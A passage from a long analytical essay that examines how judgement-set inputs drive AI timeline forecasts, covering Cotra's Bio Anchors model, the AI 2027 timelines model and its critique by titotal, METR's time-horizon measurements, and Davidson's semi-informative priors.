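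The exception was a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, which argued that Cotra's model "doesn't actually assume anything", or makes only a few very plausible assumptions, because people could replace any input with their own. Someone who thought data was the bottleneck, for instance, could raise the requirement and enter a trend in data collection. That is a reasonable defence of the framework, but anyone who quotes its default date is relying on Cotra's inputs.

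These writers all follow AI forecasting closely and had plenty of space, so they were unlikely to drop the caveats. Their record is weak evidence of what happens in a newspaper article or on a slide. One contributor to the discussion around *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) argued that an estimate with so many caveats should not have been published, though it might be useful in private. The contributor had faced a similar choice in a report on carbon-fibre composites for cars and left the number out. But Alexander could locate the model's main error only because Cotra had published each input and how she chose it.

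### One study of image classifiers

That error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on the subject and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. According to the passage in Alexander's essay, they reimplemented six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the earliest, AlexNet. The newest needed about 44 times less than AlexNet, and the requirement halved about every 16 months over that period.

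Cotra also knew of a 2013 study by Grace of progress in six domains, but relied on a colleague's recollection that its halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months rather than examining it in detail. She then assumed a still slower rate, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but cannot yet do so for a transformative model, which might also require progress on vision, language and movement at once. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment and expected some readers to prefer adjusting in the opposite direction.

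Cotra's final halving times ranged from 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She gave no explicit method for choosing them, but Hadshar inferred that she had lengthened the original times by a factor of about 1.7. The final figures were therefore Cotra's judgement about transformative AI, based on a finding about image classifiers that rested on six data points.

According to Alexander, Cotra's assumptions amounted to efficiency gains of about 30% a year, but the actual gain was about 200%, a tripling. He attributed the difference to the task used to measure progress. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2020 standards, and there was much more left to improve at the frontier. Later research found that measured progress can vary by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

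Measured in orders of magnitude, about 70% of the shortfall in Cotra's rate comes from using the image-classifier rate and about 30% from slowing it down. The image-classifier rate, a halving of required compute every 16 months, means that efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year, which is already far below a tripling.

### What the growth rate does to the date

Alexander compared the growth in effective compute that Cotra's model assumed, 3.6-fold a year, with the observed growth, 10.7-fold a year. The observed figure combines 3.6-fold growth in computation with 3.0-fold growth in efficiency. He took the observed figures from a 2025 review of a successor model by Tom Davidson, which used data from Epoch AI. His essay therefore uses 3.6 for both the assumed growth in effective compute and the observed growth in computation alone, so anyone who quotes it needs to specify which.

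Alexander described transformative AI as twelve orders of magnitude away, roughly the gap between GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP and the middle of Cotra's distribution.

| Growth in effective compute | Yearly factor | Years to close 12 orders | Years per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6 | 22 | 1.8 |
| With only the growth in computation corrected | 4.7 | 18 | 1.5 |
| With only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 | 1.1 |
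| With both corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 1.0 |

Correcting the growth rate brings the date forward by about ten years. Making the compute requirement ten times larger or smaller moves the date by less than two years, even at the slower rate. The single study of image classifiers therefore affected the median date more than an error of several orders of magnitude in the biological comparisons would have, although much of the argument about Bio Anchors concerned those comparisons.

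The anchors still matter because they differ so much. At growth of 3.6-fold a year, moving from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor adds 23 years. Hadshar described the model as very sensitive to the distribution of requirements. The table holds growth constant, whereas Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and then double about every two years. With her assumptions about chip prices and a two-year halving time for the requirement, growth after 2025 is only about 2.6-fold a year, so each order of magnitude takes 2.4 years.

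Cotra's spreadsheet also caps how far algorithms can improve, a less conspicuous judgement. For the medium-horizon anchor, the cap is three orders of magnitude. At her assumed rate, algorithms would take about 20 years to reach it, so it would hardly affect a date in the 2040s. If efficiency triples every year, algorithms reach the cap in just over six years, after which only spending and hardware can close the gap. Closing the full twelve orders of magnitude then takes about 16 years, instead of 12 without the cap. Anyone who corrects the growth rate therefore has to reconsider the cap.

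Even the "observed" tripling is an estimate, because algorithmic efficiency can't be measured directly. Hadshar cited a December 2022 Epoch AI analysis with a halving time of 0.75 years, or growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's later estimate of about 10-fold a year, combined with Alexander's figure for growth in computation, closes the gap of twelve orders of magnitude in about 8 years. Its 80% interval gives a range of about 5 to 14 years, still much shorter than the original 22. There is therefore good evidence that Cotra's rate was too slow, but considerable doubt about which rate should replace it.

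The tripling also allows a rough check on the lifetime anchor, which has the lowest compute requirement. Grok 4, the product of the largest known training run, came out about five years after Cotra's report. Five years of tripling would make its 5 × 10^26 FLOP equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the anchor's median. Yet the world economy is not growing ten times as fast as before, which was Cotra's definition of transformative AI. This counts against the lifetime anchor, though Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%.

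Other forecasters erred further in the same direction as Cotra. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, with a halving time of 1.6 years on image classification. But the superforecasters among them expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years, compared with her 2.5, and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar entered the superforecasters' median forecasts into Cotra's model, it gave a date of around 2090. The superforecasters had predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but one had already cost more by 2023.

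Cotra revised her own forecast in August 2022, moving her median from 2050 to 2040. Some of the reasons were mistakes about hardware. She had used a chip that was about to be replaced by one two to three times as powerful per dollar, and had assumed rental prices two to three times higher than large companies paid. Developers had also learned to use about half of their chips' capacity instead of a third. Together, these changes give between 6 and 14 times as much computation per dollar. That equals at most two years of progress at 3.6-fold annual growth, so most of the ten-year revision must have come from other changes in her views. She also became less confident that anyone would spend a billion dollars on a training run by 2025, which by itself would have made the date later.

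### Objections from Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about risks from advanced AI, rejected the whole method. According to Alexander, he distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. An engineer in 1900 could not have built an aeroplane with more of what was already available, but one in 1920 could build it easily. Yudkowsky also argued that timelines should be shorter than Cotra's, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find them first.

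Karnofsky replied that much of this criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make. Cotra was estimating when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, and developers might find a cheaper one. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful for setting limits on timelines. Epoch AI described the reasoning similarly. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the date it becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive.

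If Bio Anchors only sets an upper bound, as in Karnofsky's use of it, arrival in the 2030s would not refute it. This defence works much less well for Cotra's use, because she also relied on the model to choose her median. She gave a probability of only about 8% by 2030, so a reader who took the report as a forecast would have concluded that such an early date was unlikely.

Events up to early 2026 partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Alexander judged that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared and that progress had mostly come from more computation, as Cotra's framework assumed. The closest thing to a new approach was the discovery around 2024 that models do better when they use more computation on each answer, but he thought its effect was too small to explain Bio Anchors' error. He still said Yudkowsky was right that the date would be earlier than the 2050s. Yudkowsky's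 argument had allowed for either a new approach or the existing one, and the existing one turned out to be fast enough.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model was largely a wrapper around Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. If that fall continues indefinitely, a developer can eventually afford any requirement, however large. With algorithmic progress alone and no cheaper hardware, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. About three orders of magnitude more computation raised this to 52%, and another four raised it to 78%. One defender replied that these figures were unsurprising because Cotra had spread the requirement over roughly 20 orders of magnitude, so each additional order that developers can afford adds around six percentage points. Alexander added that every forecast has background conditions, such as no meteor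 hitting the Earth, and that a calculation can be informative if those conditions hold.

Nostalgebraist made his most accurate criticism almost in passing. He quoted Cotra's admission that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and pointed out that the forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. He praised her openness but thought "she spent time on the wrong things". In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and criticised her for entering the rate as a single value.

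A more general objection is that a model with so many adjustable inputs can produce whatever date its user already believes. Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input he disagreed with and arriving at a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already think.

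The same doubt applies to the claim that one bad input ruined Cotra's forecast. It assumes that she would have left the other inputs alone. If she had entered a tripling in 2020 and seen a date around 2030, she might have found it implausible and raised the requirement or tightened the cap. Cotra told Filan that before the report, Open Philanthropy already suspected a chance of at least 10% by 2036 and was acting on that basis. Her results agreed with this expectation, but that could be because the expectation was reasonable. The ten-year difference therefore shows how much the model depends on the growth rate, but not what date Cotra would have published.

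## Growth-curve parameters in the AI 2027 timelines model

The date in Cotra's model depended more on how fast effective compute grew than on her biological comparisons. In the timelines model behind AI 2027, much depends on whether growth speeds up, and by how much. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published in April alongside the scenario, estimates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the company's best engineer on every coding task, but far faster and more cheaply. The model has two versions. The simpler one extends the trend in AI's time horizon, and the other adds estimates of the gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. Lifland gave more weight to the second, but the simpler one shows the effect of the growth curve more clearly.

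### From a 15-minute horizon to a date

The trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each system's success rate to how long the tasks take people. On its curve, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% success rate at a task length of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic started every run of their model from this 15-minute time horizon.

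METR's data gave a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 but 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the shorter figure was based on few data points. Another coding benchmark gave 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

For the shape of the curve, Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth in which each doubling takes longer than the one before. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes T months, *n* doublings take

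T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

The right-hand side follows from multiplying the sum in brackets by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original sum. The other terms cancel, leaving 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is a tenth of the sum. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/0.1. With T at 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into that time, whatever the starting horizon.

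Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon, which takes about 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, or about 250 hours, which takes about 10 doublings. The table shows how long each would take if AI did not speed up research. It also includes a horizon of 1,200 years, the upper end of Lifland's 80% interval.

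| Required time horizon | Months with no shortening | Months with 5% shortening | Months with 10% shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 | 36 | 29 |
| 10 years | 73 | 51 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 104 | 63 | 41 |
| Infinite | Never | 90 | 45 |

The 10% shortening halves the time needed to reach the ten-year threshold. It also makes disagreements about the threshold matter much less. Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians are 28 months apart with no shortening, but less than eight months apart with 10%. With the 10% shortening, the curve reaches 1,200 years only four months after it reaches ten.

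The full model also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research, which makes all the forecast dates earlier. AI Futures Project later reported that with Lifland's median settings, the full model gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth, so the choice of curve still changed the date by 20 months.

### Where the 10% came from

Lifland and Jurkovic gave reasons to expect faster doublings, but no reason for choosing 10%. The closest thing to a reason was a note on a graph elsewhere in AI 2027, which suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step is nearly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the note is consistent with the 10% figure. But it gives no evidence that the later step is twice as easy. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique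 of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged that the group had not spent much time comparing functions and had used a simple one.

The 10% was therefore a placeholder, while the 4.5-month doubling time was a judgement estimate that Lifland and Jurkovic reached by weighing several measured trends.

In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and objected that the simulations varied most inputs but held the 10% fixed. Lifland had by then revised the model to include a range, as titotal acknowledged. The revision moved the median date by only one month, because a range centred on 10% makes some runs earlier and others later. Changing the central value has a much larger effect, as the table shows.

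The critique also objected to the fixed starting horizon, because METR's graph had error bars. AI Futures Project replied that using a range would make little difference, and the formula supports this. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which takes 4.5 months under exponential growth and less than one month with the 10% shortening.

Past data cannot determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One had the same form as Lifland and Jurkovic's, and in the best fit each doubling took 8.4% less time than the one before, so their figure of 10% was at least plausible. The other curve accelerated more gently and fitted about as well. By 2030, the first curve gives an infinite time horizon, while the second gives a horizon of a few months.

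*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later reanalysis with a more elaborate statistical model, reached a similar conclusion. Four trend shapes fitted the existing data equally well. AI would reach a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 if the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, or between July 2028 and March 2032 if it curves upwards.

### The 15-nanosecond test

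The 45-month limit does not depend on the starting horizon, so the simulation can still give an early arrival date when that horizon is absurdly short. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, so reaching the same threshold from there takes about 36 more doublings. These would add more than 13 years under exponential growth, but less than eight months if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

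AI Futures Project answered that if growth is superexponential, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the starting doubling time, so that it falls to 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. Under this rule, growth from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

This is a good answer to the objection that superexponential growth is absurd in itself. But it means that the starting horizon and the doubling time have to change together, and the original model let users change one without the other. In his May 2025 revision, Lifland had advised anyone who greatly lowered the starting horizon to also lower the probability of superexponential growth.

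### Arguments for superexponential growth

AI Futures Project defended superexponential growth mainly on theoretical grounds. An AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives, growth must have been faster than exponential at some point. METR's researchers had made the same argument in their original paper.

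Because the argument relies on measuring tasks by how long they take people, an infinite horizon requires an AI to do whatever people can do given enough time, not to solve every conceivable problem. To make this more plausible, Lifland imagined human coders sped up 100-fold, who could make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the coders could recognise a correct result, they would succeed more than 80% of the time.

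titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, because a person with an enormous amount of time could accomplish a great deal. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves been unsure in April 2025. They noted that an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks got longer, in which case its horizon would stay finite. By December, AI Futures Project considered this possible but much less likely.

The group's other argument is that very short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, while very long ones depend on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Improving these general skills helps with many long tasks at once, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should take less progress than going from one minute to two. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from large numbers of examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for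 year-long projects.

Both sides agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data was weak evidence. AI Futures Project also withdrew an argument about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. As titotal had pointed out, a shrinking delay makes past progress look faster than it was.

After this exchange, AI Futures Project concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more than 45% probability. Its arguments support some eventual acceleration, but they don't establish when it begins or how strong it is. Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration would start somewhere between week-long and month-long tasks, whereas the original curve accelerated from 15-minute tasks.

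To check the 10%, Lifland estimated how hard doublings would be at different task lengths, without looking at what his answers implied for the parameter. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling would take about 7% less time than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. The original function seemed too aggressive for short tasks relative to long ones, but he found no better function that was similarly simple. The successor model keeps the same form with a median of 8%. This value is a judgement estimate, and Lifland described the evidence for it as weak. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, reaching a ten-year threshold takes 42 months at 8%, compared with 37 at 10%.

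### The publicised graph

AI 2027's website showed a curve of rising time horizons in which, according to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier. titotal noticed that the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the model and said it was only meant to give "a rough sense" of the model. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest AI systems in METR's data, which made the fit look better.

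Members of the team that drew the illustrative curve treated it as a forecast themselves. Scott Alexander, who had helped write the scenario, presented a new result as support for "the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo wrote that new data seemed consistent with AI 2027's superexponential prediction, though he added that it was "way too early to call".

The AI Futures Project apologised and agreed that it should have plotted a real run of the model or labelled the curve more clearly. Lifland had planned to do so but ran out of time. The group also found a bug that titotal had missed. The code applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of doublings of the horizon itself.

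The group still thought titotal had exaggerated the importance of the mistake. The curve was supposed to show what happens in the scenario, but it rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the new results would have looked even more favourable beside a real run. The group may be right about the direction of the error, but readers who compared new results with the published curve were not testing the model.

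The other version of the model had a similar mismatch between the curve it displayed and the dates it simulated. Lifland and Jurkovic showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and the curve reached their target score in 2026. The simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had set by hand, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first wrote that the forecast had omitted these dates, then corrected the claim because a table listed them. AI Futures Project explained that the fitted curve had informed the dates, and clarified the text. A reader who saw only the curve could easily have thought that the simulation used it.

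### Bugs, bounties and revisions

The largest error titotal found was in how the model represents AI speeding up research. With Lifland's settings, the model multiplies the pace of research by about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder arrives. When titotal ran the model backwards to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down.

AI Futures Project traced this to a bug in the formula for intermediate values. The code gave a multiplier of 3.06 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, where Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later. Lifland had not run the model backwards before publishing, and the group acknowledged that doing so would have exposed the bug.

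The group had offered bounties for criticism, and it paid $500 to titotal and another $500 to Peter Johnson, whose comments had prompted most of the May 2025 revision. That revision moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029. About 13 of those 18 months came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. With the bug fixed as well, the median became November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

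The AI Futures Project considered such corrections normal in a young field. It noted that errors also occur in the opposite direction, as in Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors, whose median moves from about 2040 to about 2030 with corrected inputs.

titotal and AI Futures Project disagreed more fundamentally about what a model with so little data is good for. titotal did not object to "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise, but did object to people presenting them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them. AI Futures Project replied that people already have to make decisions that depend on timelines, such as whether to go to law school, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. It agreed that the forecast had lacked an explicit disclaimer and added one in December 2025, saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

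### The horizon at which coding is automated

METR measures the time horizon that AI systems have reached. Nobody has measured the horizon at which a company could automate its coding, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to assume one.

Lifland thought an AI that could fairly consistently complete tasks involving six months of real work should be able to automate large coding projects. He raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale for two main reasons. First, METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback. Second, the people METR timed were competent but often unfamiliar with the code, so tasks looked longer than they would be for a company's own engineers. On problems in METR's own software, such outsiders took 5 to 18 times longer. His ten years corresponds to six months of real work by top engineers, so anyone who quotes it needs to specify the scale.

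Jurkovic thought even a one-month horizon on METR's scale would let AI automate large parts of AI research with a little human help. The two forecasters' medians differ by a factor of 80, and Lifland's 80% interval runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400.

These thresholds can change without any new measurement of what automation requires. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time of four months, this would bring the date about six months closer under exponential growth. The update also made the forecast earlier by shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, but that change was based largely on new METR data.

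A claim that METR's data show coding will be automated in 2027 would therefore combine a measured trend with an assumed acceleration and an assumed threshold.

### How people misread METR's graph

People also draw conclusions that the measured trend does not support. Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind it, listed several in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). The most basic mistake is to treat the time horizon as how long an AI can work on its own, even though an AI that succeeds at a task usually finishes it much faster than a person would.

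The estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa saw little point in asking whether one model was 10% or 20% ahead of another.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. It is 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer visually than for software tasks. METR's software tasks are self-contained and mostly well defined, and none involves repeated exchanges with a person. They therefore can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need regular feedback from a manager or could replace an employee entirely.

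Nor does a 50% horizon of four hours mean that a company can delegate all its four-hour tasks. Some are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The 80% horizon that Lifland and Jurkovic used is somewhat more demanding, but METR does not estimate it independently. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at success rate *p* as

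h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Both horizons come from the same two numbers. Kwa noted that an AI that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. Until March 2026 METR had also been fitting the curve with an unintended penalty term.

The reanalysis of METR's data found that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR does not model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Correcting a tenfold error would add about 15 months to an exponential forecast that starts from a 15-minute horizon, but only two or three months to one with a ten-year threshold in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

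Equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The model's 15-minute starting point lies within this easier range, so some of the acceleration before it may be an effect of the scale.

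Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the graph more harshly, saying it gives "a sheen of rigor" to a story many people already believe. Kwa still stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months, which depends much less on the exact horizon of any one AI system. Extending that trend in a straight line gives a one-month horizon in 2030.

METR's tasks have also become too easy for the newest systems. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these included longer and more open-ended tasks, and AI systems remained weaker at judgement than at coding.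 When METR asked the systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful. This supports Lifland's decision to set his threshold well above the length of the real projects he had in mind.

### The successor model

AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave dates about five years later than the original model when both used superexponential growth and Lifland's median settings. The group attributed about two years of the difference to a smaller speed-up from AI doing research. It attributed about a year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computation to run experiments, and revised parameters, so the growth curve was not the main reason for the later dates.

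The curve still strongly affected the new model's forecasts. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that changing the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets could move the forecast date for the automation of coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there was little data on the parameter's value.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) agreed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that different views of the curve "can lead to vastly different predictions". They also wrote that it was unclear which horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to automated coding. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

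Forecasting uplift requires much less extrapolation than forecasting time horizon. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that present uplift is 2× and that 20× is required. His simple version of the model assumes that the amount above 1× doubles every five months. That amount must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would take 18 months. That is only three months less, whereas the same assumption halved the wait for a ten-year time horizon.

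The three authors also forecast the date from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. They found this mildly encouraging, but acknowledged in the update that they might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

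## Prior and conditional probabilities set by judgement

The AI 2027 forecasters extended a measured trend in what AI systems can do. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy instead asked what a forecaster could say while ignoring AI's abilities. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned once a year how much labour and computing power had gone into AI research, and that nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

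A prior is a probability that someone assigns before considering certain evidence and then updates in light of it. Davidson's prior depends mostly on the chance that researchers would succeed in their first year, which nobody can measure.

### One trial a year

Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and updated his estimate after every sunrise. Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial and counted every year so far as a failure.

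Suppose the chance of success in the first year is 1/m. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(m + n), so the chance of another failure is (m + n − 1)/(m + n). The chance of *k* more failures in a row is the product of *k* such fractions. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1). The chance of success within those *k* years is therefore

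k/(m + n + k − 1)

Davidson counted from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that is usually taken as the start of AI research. That gives 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 more trials by the end of 2036.

| Chance of success in the first year | Years of research for an even chance of success | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 19.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% |
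| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.5% |

The top row uses Laplace's own starting value of 1/2, a conventional way to express complete ignorance. Davidson rejected it because it would have given researchers a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. That figure also depends on an arbitrary trial length. It falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month. The 1/2 is a placeholder, and Davidson used its result, about 20% by 2036, as a first estimate whose faults he could then correct.

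### From 1/300 to 8%

To choose a better value, Davidson looked for projects comparable to building AGI. He thought the most informative comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop, and he listed 11 scientific and technological successes with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list left out failed efforts, he included a conservative estimate of 1/300 alongside an optimistic one of 1/50. Better data were available for mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, but he doubted that proving a conjecture resembled building AGI. He also compared AGI with technologies that transformed work and society, assuming that there had been two in history.

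Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a central value of about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He called all the arguments "fairly weak" and thought that someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. A factor of three lowers the probability for 2036 from 4.2% to 1.6% or raises it to 8.9%. The 1/300 is therefore a judgement estimate, but it has too little evidence behind it to be quoted alone.

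His headline figure was 8%, almost twice the 4.2% in the table, because he also counted trials in other ways. In one version, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI. In another, it is a fixed percentage increase in the computation used to develop the largest systems. Davidson expected both quantities to grow quickly, which would fit many more trials into the years before 2036. His central estimates were 8% for researchers' time and 15% for computation. He gave these two versions and the calendar-year version a weight of 30% each, leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted sum is

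0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% ≈ 8%

The full calculation also adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI so far and allows for a later starting date. Davidson set the weights "using intuition". With other inputs he found plausible, the result ranged from 1% to 18%.

Davidson acknowledged that real research is not a series of identical trials. He replied that the choice of inputs affected his results much more than the choice of framework. But he also said he sometimes adjusted the inputs according to which final probabilities seemed reasonable. That is a sensible way to form a prior, but it means the 8% can't independently support the intuitions that helped produce it.

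Davidson's more robust conclusion was that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was only weak evidence that it would not arrive soon afterwards. If the annual chance started at 1/300, 64 years of failure would lower it only to 1/364. Within his framework, someone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

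As Davidson explained in his summary for Open Philanthropy, the estimate ignores what AI researchers have achieved. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version with a first-year chance of 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the remaining ten years, whether AI has stagnated since 2020 or improved enormously. Someone who wants a forecast has to add that evidence, which is why Davidson called his result a prior.

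### How others quoted the prior

Later in 2021, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* summarised the available forecasts in a table. It listed Bio Anchors and a survey of AI researchers as "probability estimates", but put Davidson's report under "angles on the burden of proof", along with other arguments about how sceptical people should be to begin with. Karnofsky also explained that Davidson's report used only basic information about the time and resources spent on AI. The report's entry read "Central estimates: 8% by 2036; 13% by 2060; 20% by 2100."

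Karnofsky therefore presented the number as a prior, although the word appeared only in the report's abbreviated title. He left out the ranges of 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100. He also described the result as a probability of transformative AI rather than AGI, and said in a footnote that the table was simplified to show a single set of probabilities. His own forecast for 2060 was about 50%, nearly four times Davidson's 13%, so he had clearly updated on other evidence.

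The caveats are in the table's headings and in the question beside the entry, so anyone who copies only the entry leaves them out. The 8% then looks like an alternative to Bio Anchors' figure of more than 10% for the same year, although Davidson deliberately excluded the kind of evidence that Cotra used. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside check, found Karnofsky's probabilities reasonable in light of "the forecasts" in the reports he cited. The phrase groups the prior with the other results, though Davidson had also used the word "forecast".

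Epoch AI's visual guide, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), kept more of the context, quoting the 8% along with the condition that nobody had yet built AGI. A more recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), sensibly values the method more as a check on other models than for its specific outputs. But it also describes the priors as drawing on "base rates from technological development more broadly", which makes Davidson's judgement sound more like a measurement. A base rate is how often something happens in a known set of cases, and Davidson had one only for mathematical conjectures, which he considered the least informative comparison. For the comparison he trusted most, he had 11 successes and no count of failures.

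### Six premises and their product

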